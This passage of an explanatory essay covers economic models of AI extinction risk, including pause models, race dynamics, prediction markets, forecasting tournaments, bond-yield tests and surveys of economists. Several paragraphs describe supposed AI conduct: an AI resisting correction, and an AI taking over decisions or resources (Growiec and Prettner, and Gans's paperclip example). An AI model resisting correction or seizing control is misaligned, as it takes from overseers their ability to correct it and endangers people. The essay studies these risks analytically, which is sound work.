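In slides from October 2025, Jones makes the smaller claim that spending $100 billion a year would be easy to justify. That is about $300 a year for each American, or $3,000 over ten years. Jones puts the present value of an average American life ten years from now at roughly $7 million, so the spending would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.96%. This test is much easier to pass, but nobody knows how much risk $100 billion a year would remove.

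Such spending can be justified without concern for the distant future. Carl Shulman, who had argued with Hanson in 2008, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley make the same point using ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

### Invented risks and a planner without rivals

Jones describes the yearly extinction risks of 1% and 2% in his first model as "completely made up". Yet under log utility, society runs AI for 40 years if the risk is 1% and not at all if it is 2%. The models are therefore more useful for finding which assumptions most affect the answer than for deciding whether to stop running AI.

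The first model also assumes that growth is zero whenever AI is off. In an extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Thomas Houlden lets the economy grow by 2% a year without AI. With nearly logarithmic utility, this shortens the optimal period of AI use from 37 years to 15, because people give up less by switching AI off. In another case, the same change makes any use of AI unacceptable.

Houlden also models a pause before society uses AI, during which each year of safety research cuts the yearly risk by 10% or 20%. His original results favoured a pause only when the risk fell quickly and either the discount rate was low or utility was close to logarithmic. In one case, the best pause lasted five years and cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%. In August 2025 he announced that an error had made his code return solutions that were not the best overall, and that the corrected code showed pauses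 to be worthwhile in more cases.

A rough calculation with Jones's simple model also favours pausing. Suppose AI brings 30% growth at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, risk aversion is 2 and people discount the future by 2% a year. Waiting a year loses about 0.15% of the value of the future. If safety research during that year cuts the yearly risk by a tenth, it saves about 0.5%. The result depends on the pause producing safety research, which Houlden stresses is not automatic.

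Jones and Houlden both assume a single planner who decides for everyone. Real companies and governments have rivals, and Jones notes in his slides that AI laboratories impose risks on others without bearing all of the consequences. He suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals who could each deploy human-level AI. A planner who cares about both would wait until its value exceeds

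(I + 2 × (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

where I is the cost of deployment, π the chance that it is safe, and D each side's loss in a catastrophe. If deployment costs nothing, is 90% safe and would cost each side 100 in a catastrophe, the planner requires a value of at least 22. Someone who ignores the other side's loss requires only 11. Fear of the rival makes matters worse. In the model, those who worry most about extinction and trust their rival's safety work least have the strongest incentive to race. A country could therefore accept Jones's calculation completely and still build AI sooner than he would recommend.

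Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, keep the planner but allow the danger to arrive later. In their account, extinction can follow if advanced AI arrives (probability p₁), takes over important decisions (p₂) and has goals that conflict with human welfare (p₃). It can also follow if the AI's goals are good at first but it resists correction when circumstances change (p₄):

risk = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

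If each probability is one half, the risk is 19%. With a realistic level of risk aversion, Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would pay a lot to reduce the danger, and might refuse to develop such AI if the risk could not be eliminated. As in Jones's model, only unbounded utility reverses this preference, and even then the planner would pay a lot for safety.

### Whether growth itself makes people safer

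Jones assumes that growth and survival conflict. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that in the long run they usually do not. If the world's present technology carries a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe, people who take ten years to move beyond it face a total risk of about 1%. Taking five years would halve that. If they stopped advancing, they would face the same risk every year until a catastrophe eventually destroyed them.

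Faster growth also makes people richer, and richer people will give up more consumption for safety. If risk aversion is above 1, the yearly risk can rise as technology advances and then fall quickly enough that civilization has a chance of lasting. In one illustration, the chance of long-term survival is about 65%, and jumping ten years ahead in technology raises it by 0.7 percentage points.

This argument works best when the danger comes from technology that already exists, such as nuclear weapons, but in Jones's model it comes from introducing a new technology. For risks of that kind, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the effect of faster progress is ambiguous. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they object to models in which standing still is perfectly safe. The objection applies to Jones's model, in which a society that rejects AI faces no risk of extinction.

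Their planner also has no rivals. A commenter in a 2019 forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* pointed out that fear of conquest can lead countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth can increase the danger if policy fails badly enough, and an arms race could be such a failure.

This work grew out of effective altruism. Aschenbrenner wrote the first version while at Columbia University. Trammell mentored him, and the Centre for Effective Altruism and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supported the work. Open Philanthropy also supported the later paper. Aschenbrenner has since worked on AI safety at OpenAI and founded an investment firm focused on AI.

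### Other economists on catastrophe

Richard Posner, a judge who helped found the economic analysis of law, applied cost-benefit reasoning to human extinction in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He considered the remote possibility that a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth. If extinction would cost $600 trillion and the yearly chance of such an accident is 1 in 10 million, the expected cost is $60 million a year, which he thought worth comparing with the benefits of the research. Posner included superintelligent robots among his possible catastrophes but focused on others.

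In a 2009 paper on climate change, Martin Weitzman of Harvard showed that unless extreme warming is unlikely enough, the expected loss can be infinite, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down. This happens because, in his model, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Jones avoids an infinite loss by giving extinction a utility of zero, so the most people can lose is the value of their lives. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among other possible disasters but did not model them.

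In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman show that delaying a technology's adoption can be best when some of its harms are irreversible and people learn about them over time. For example, a technology might bring $10 trillion in benefits if safe, but have a 5% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage. Adopting it now is worth $4.5 trillion on average. If waiting a year costs $1 trillion in benefits but reveals whether the technology is safe, waiting is worth about $8.6 trillion. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster potential growth can justify slower adoption if it increases the possible damage. They are mainly concerned with misuse, such as disinformation, rather than with an AI that seizes power.

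Jones takes his account of the danger largely from writers on AI safety, citing Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Ord. He illustrates the problem with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's question about how people could forever keep power over entities more powerful than themselves. Growiec and Prettner draw their reasons for expecting an AI takeover from much the same literature.

Joshua Gans, one of the organizers of the 2017 conference, also started from Bostrom's argument but questioned it. Bostrom had imagined a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which takes over the world's resources to do so. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), Gans supposes that the AI would first have to create another AI that specializes in gaining power. That new AI might take the resources for itself, just as people fear the first one will, so the paperclip AI could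 be better off not creating it. This reason for restraint disappears if the AI can gain power by improving itself or can reliably give its successor the same goals.

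## Prediction markets, forecasting tournaments and what economists now expect

Calculating how much danger AI's benefits justify requires a probability of disaster, and Jones had to assume one. Some economists think betting would produce better estimates. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price of a contract serves as a probability. Hanson was promoting such markets before he trained as an economist, and people who worry about AI now routinely use forecasting sites.

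### Idea futures

In his 1990 paper on gambling and science, Hanson complained that academics get ahead by being popular with colleagues rather than by being right. He proposed a remedy called "idea futures". A bank sells a pair of coupons for $10, one worth $10 if a scientific claim proves true and the other if it proves false. The bank takes no risk because it will redeem exactly one. The buyer keeps one coupon and sells the other. If the "true" coupon trades at $3.20, the price implies a 32% chance that the claim is true.

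In one of his examples, a foundation that wants to know the mass of the neutrino puts millions into a betting market instead of choosing a laboratory to fund. A laboratory spends $300,000 on a measurement, finds that a high mass is much less likely than the odds imply, and quietly bets against a high mass. It then publishes its result and makes $400,000 as other people accept it.

Hanson credited the idea to conversations with friends, most of them connected with the hypertext company Xanadu. But Edward Leamer, an academic economist outside that circle, had published a similar "half-baked scheme" in 1986, which Hanson later acknowledged in *Leamer's 1986 Idea Futures Proposal* on Overcoming Bias.

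### How a market scoring rule works

An ordinary market needs at least two people who want to bet on the same question, and obscure questions may not attract them. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed a solution to this "thin market" problem, and Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, worked out its properties. A sponsor posts a probability, and anyone may change it. Whoever does so eventually receives

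b × log(new probability ÷ old probability)

where the probabilities are those of the outcome that actually occurs, and b is an amount of money the sponsor chooses. If the trader made that outcome look less likely, the payment is negative and the trader owes money.

Suppose b is $100 and the sponsor starts at 50%. Ann moves the probability to 80%, and Bob then moves it to 70%:

| | If the event happens | If it does not |
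|---|---|---|
| Ann (50% to 80%) | gains $47 | loses $92 |
| Bob (80% to 70%) | loses $13 | gains $41 |
| Sponsor | pays $34 | gains $51 |

If Ann believes the chance is 80%, she expects to make about $19. Exaggerating by moving the probability to 90% would lower her expected profit to $15. The amount the sponsor pays depends only on the first and last probabilities, however many people trade in between, and cannot exceed $69 in this example.

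Under this rule, ten separate yes-or-no questions would cost the sponsor at most $693. A single market covering all 1,024 combinations of their answers would cost no more, and it would also let traders bet on how likely one event is if another happens.

Hanson had reasonable evidence that betting markets forecast well. The Iowa Electronic Markets, where people bet on American presidential elections, had beaten major opinion polls in 451 of 591 comparisons, and a market inside Hewlett-Packard had beaten the company's official sales forecasts six times out of eight. But these questions all resolved within months, so traders who were wrong lost money soon enough to learn from it.

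### The Policy Analysis Market

In 2001 the military research agency DARPA began to fund prediction markets. One grant went to Net Exchange, a firm founded by John Ledyard, who had taught Hanson at Caltech. Hanson's *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* describes the project he and the firm designed. Traders would forecast military activity, political instability and economic growth in eight Middle Eastern countries. They could also bet on combinations, such as how withdrawing American troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there.

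In an early trial, a dozen students made only about a dozen trades in several days. The team then compared trading systems in a laboratory, where six traders had five minutes to set 255 prices, enough to cover every combination of eight yes-or-no questions. An automated market maker gave the most accurate results.

Public trading never began. On 28 July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan accused the Pentagon of planning to let people bet on terrorism, and DARPA withdrew the next day. In *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (2003), Wyden's office celebrated the end of an $8 million scheme to sell futures on assassinations, coups and missile attacks.

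Hanson calls the accusation false, since the plan was to forecast the stability of countries, not individual attacks. But the project's website had used the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack as sample topics. Even DARPA's own announcement, *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), described the wider programme's aim as predicting terrorist attacks in order to prevent them. The fear that someone might kill to win a bet was less reasonable, because the designers had limited each bet to a few tens of dollars.

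The intelligence agencies stayed interested, and their research arm, IARPA, later paid for two more of Hanson's markets. The first, on foreign events, had about 300 users a month, according to *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016). The team planned for ten times as many in the second, on science and technology.

### Metaculus and Manifold

In 1990 Hanson suggested getting around gambling laws with a game played by email for "bragging rights", though he warned that incentives would be suspect without money. The two forecasting sites best known among people concerned about AI risk closely resemble that game.

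Metaculus, which the physicists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin helped found in 2015, is a forecasting site rather than a market. Users submit probabilities, which the site scores and combines. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Manifold, which opened a few years later, is a market that runs mainly on play money. Anyone can write a question there, and an automated market maker trades with any user, as in Hanson's scheme, but with a different formula. The blogger Scott Alexander gave Manifold's founders an early grant.

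Forecasting sites changed how people argue about AI, because a forecast date that moves is easy to quote. In the spring of 2022, after several impressive new models came out, Metaculus's median date for a weak form of general AI moved from the early 2040s to the late 2020s. But forecasters choose whether to take part, and many already follow AI closely.

### Tetlock's tournaments

Superforecasting developed separately, in psychology. Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting predictions from 284 political and economic experts, and in 2005 reported that the experts did little better than simple rules. In 2011 IARPA started a forecasting tournament, in which Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led a team of volunteers. Each year they called the most accurate 2% of the volunteers "superforecasters".

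Economists trust prices because people who are wrong lose money and leave the market. Tetlock measures people's accuracy, puts the best forecasters in teams and combines their answers statistically. When Pavel Atanasov, Tetlock and others compared the two methods using data from the tournament, the market beat a simple average of forecasts, but a weighted average that favoured accurate forecasters beat the market.

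Extinction is hard to forecast with either method. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to it, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find. Ezra Karger is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found.

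### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

From June to October 2022, the institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimate risks from AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams, and earned money for accuracy and for persuading others. Because nobody can yet score forecasts about 2100, the organizers also rewarded participants for predicting what others would say.

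According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of debate did not materially change either side's views, despite incentives to share good arguments. Participants' explanations afterwards included slow replies, hastily written notes and teams of near-strangers.

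The experts were also unusual. About 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and around half of the experts dropped out. All such estimates may also depend on the answer format. In a separate survey of the public, people who gave the risk of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 10,000", produced estimates about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. The format probably affects experts and superforecasters less, but nobody had tested this.

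By mid-2025 the organizers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows how little chance the participants had given to AI progress that then happened:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
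| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where they were again more optimistic. The climate technology specialists expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and extending the existing trend was more accurate than the typical individual in either group.

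People's accuracy on these questions had no clear relation to their views on extinction, so the scores are little help in judging whether 3% or 0.38% is nearer the truth. They do show that good general forecasters had badly underestimated the pace of AI progress.

### Bets that nobody can collect

A prediction market on human extinction has a worse problem than slow feedback. Nobody would be left to redeem a coupon that pays $10 if humanity dies out, so its price should be close to zero whatever traders believe. Hanson recognized this in 1990, when he wrote that few people would bet on nuclear war destroying most of civilization, or on technology making everyone too rich to care about money. An AI takeoff could lead to either outcome, so ordinary market prices will tend to understate the probability of both.

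One way around this is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, gave Yudkowsky $100. If unaligned AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. At a real interest rate of 2%, $100 would grow to $129 over those 13 years, so the bet favors a pessimist who thinks the chance of the world ending this way by then is above about 35%.

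The bet amounts to a loan at a high interest rate, which suggests looking for the same beliefs in the market for ordinary loans.

### What interest rates should show

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made that argument in *AGI and the EMH*, a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The "EMH" of the title is the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what investors know. If people expect to be much richer in 20 years, they have less reason to save now. If they expect to be dead, they have less reason still. Either way they save less and borrow more, which pushes up interest rates. In the standard formula,

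real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × growth

where the real rate is the rate after inflation, growth is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to consumption that rises over time. With impatience of 1%, growth of 1.5% and γ equal to 1, the rate is 2.5%. Growth of 30% would raise it to 31%, and a 5% yearly risk of extinction would raise it to 7.5%.

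Chow, Halperin and Mazlish supported the formula with data from many countries, where real rates tended to be higher when forecasters expected faster growth, and with research showing that people save less when they expect shorter lives. They preferred interest rates to share prices because share prices could move either way. Faster growth raises profits, but higher rates make future profits worth less today.

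When they wrote, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 1.6%. They concluded that investors weren't expecting transformative AI, good or bad, within 30 years. By the end of 2025 the yield was about 2.5%, which was higher but still ordinary.

However, this test detects only strong beliefs. At a yield of 2.5%, a bond that pays $100 in 30 years sells for $48. If investors came to believe there was a one-in-seven chance that everyone would be dead or too rich to care about the money by then, the bond would be worth six sevenths as much, or $41, and its yield would rise only to 3.0%. Even a 50% chance would raise it only to 4.9%. Current rates therefore suggest that investors don't think a takeoff is likely, but they may still consider it a serious possibility.

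Interest rates can also mislead in both directions. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which would lower rates. Large government deficits or heavy borrowing to build data centres can raise them even if nobody expects a takeoff. Investors may also not have thought about whether a takeoff is coming. Someone who has could then profit by borrowing at today's rates, but might have to wait decades to be proved right.

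In 2025 the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term bond yields fell around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. The formula implies that investors either lowered their growth forecasts or came to think extreme outcomes less likely. This doesn't fit the expectation that each new model would convince investors that transformative AI was coming, although the sample is only a handful of releases and other news affects bonds too.

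### Asking economists directly

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, including Halperin, Trammell and Tetlock, surveyed five groups directly for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded the work.

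The survey was demanding. It took eight hours on average, and economists received $100 an hour. Respondents estimated the chances of three levels of AI ability by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do nearly all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and can compress years of research into months or days.

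AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as people are now. Economists gave the slow scenario an average probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13%, and the public gave it 18%.

Respondents then forecast American economic growth, first given everything they believed and then on the assumption of rapid progress. Karger and colleagues combine the two AI groups in the results:

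| Median forecast of yearly growth | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' overall forecast is higher than the roughly 2% that most official and private forecasters expect. In the rapid scenario, the economists thought the economy would be 25% larger by 2050 than in their overall forecast. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55%, with AI causing roughly half of the drop, or about 10 million jobs. They expected workers' share of output to fall from about 55% to 45%.

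They were far from certain, with a typical 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in 2050 if progress is rapid. None of the groups' medians was close to the 30% annual growth that Davidson and others have discussed.

In their written reasons, economists mentioned that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of power and chips, and some pointed to weak links. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which summarizes the study, adds that several doubted a rich country could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has.

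That summary's description of the respondents as "leading economists" is generous. Only two came from the list of well-known economists, and fewer than two in five had published in one of the profession's top five journals. About 3% of the 4,866 experts of all kinds the researchers invited finished the survey. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, which made little difference, but they could not adjust for respondents being unusually willing to spend a day thinking about AI.

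### Disagreement about effects, not arrival

Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about what AI will be able to do. On that view, a sceptic who came to believe that machines would soon do most jobs would also forecast enormous growth.

Karger and colleagues found that economists disagree about growth in 2030 mainly because they disagree about how fast the economy would grow at a given level of AI capability. This accounted for 16.1% of the variation in their forecasts, while disagreement about how capable AI would become accounted for 0.3%. Most of the variation, about 79%, was each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario, and about 5% was uncertainty about which scenario would occur.

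This result is partly arithmetic. The median economist expected growth of 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress, so becoming certain of rapid progress would raise their forecast from about 2.5% to 3.3%. Because expected growth differs so little between scenarios, disagreement about which one will happen can't produce much disagreement about growth.

The scenarios are also broad. When two economists imagine "rapid progress", one may picture machines barely past the threshold and the other machines far beyond it, and the method would count that as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming that robots would lag behind software.

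Still, if the finding is right, better AI models alone will not persuade economists, who would also need evidence that firms can put the models to work quickly.

### Are economists underreacting?

The forecasts for total factor productivity are the strongest evidence that they are. Economists thought rapid progress would raise its annual growth in 2050 from 1.5% to 2.5%. The computer boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 points. So they expect machines that outperform people at most mental and physical tasks to add only about one and a half times as much to productivity growth as office computers and the early internet did. In the models of Trammell and Korinek, or of Erdil and Besiroglu, such machines would make growth many times faster.

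The forecasts also show signs of anchoring. The survey displayed historical figures prominently beside each question, and Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have stuck too closely to them. In February 2026 a separate panel run by the institute gave rapid progress a higher probability than respondents to this survey had, yet its economic forecasts were hardly different. The superforecasters' record from the 2022 tournament also gives little reason to trust cautious forecasts of AI. By late 2026 AI agents often finished programming tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so at least in software the slow scenario looks too slow.

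In the economists' defence, those 2022 forecasts were wrong about test scores, which are weak evidence of how quickly a hospital or a building firm will change. Extending existing trends beat most individual forecasters in the same tournament, and the trend in American growth is close to 2.5%. People who work on AI had good reason to give dramatic answers, yet they expected growth of only 5.3% in 2050 even if AI progressed rapidly.

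The overall forecast of 2.5% is easier to defend than the forecast of 3.5% given rapid progress. The overall forecast could be right simply because progress turns out slower, while the 3.5% forecast requires weak links or politics to hold back very capable machines for 20 years after they arrive. That is possible, but the usual comparison with electricity supports it only weakly, because electric motors could not plan their own installation or do the research needed to improve themselves.

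Economists were much less cautious about policy. About 72% supported retraining for displaced workers, and 56% supported a "Manhattan Project" of about $120 billion a year to speed up AI. Only 14% wanted a job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public. None of the survey's six policies aimed to reduce the risk of catastrophe, though a few respondents mentioned extinction as something that could lower GDP.

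Better data could narrow the disagreement before 2030, when the first of these forecasts can be checked. Cunningham, Halperin, Trammell and their co-authors ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Those figures would show how close AI research is to accelerating on its own, but not how fast the rest of the economy can absorb the results, which is what most of the economists disagree about.
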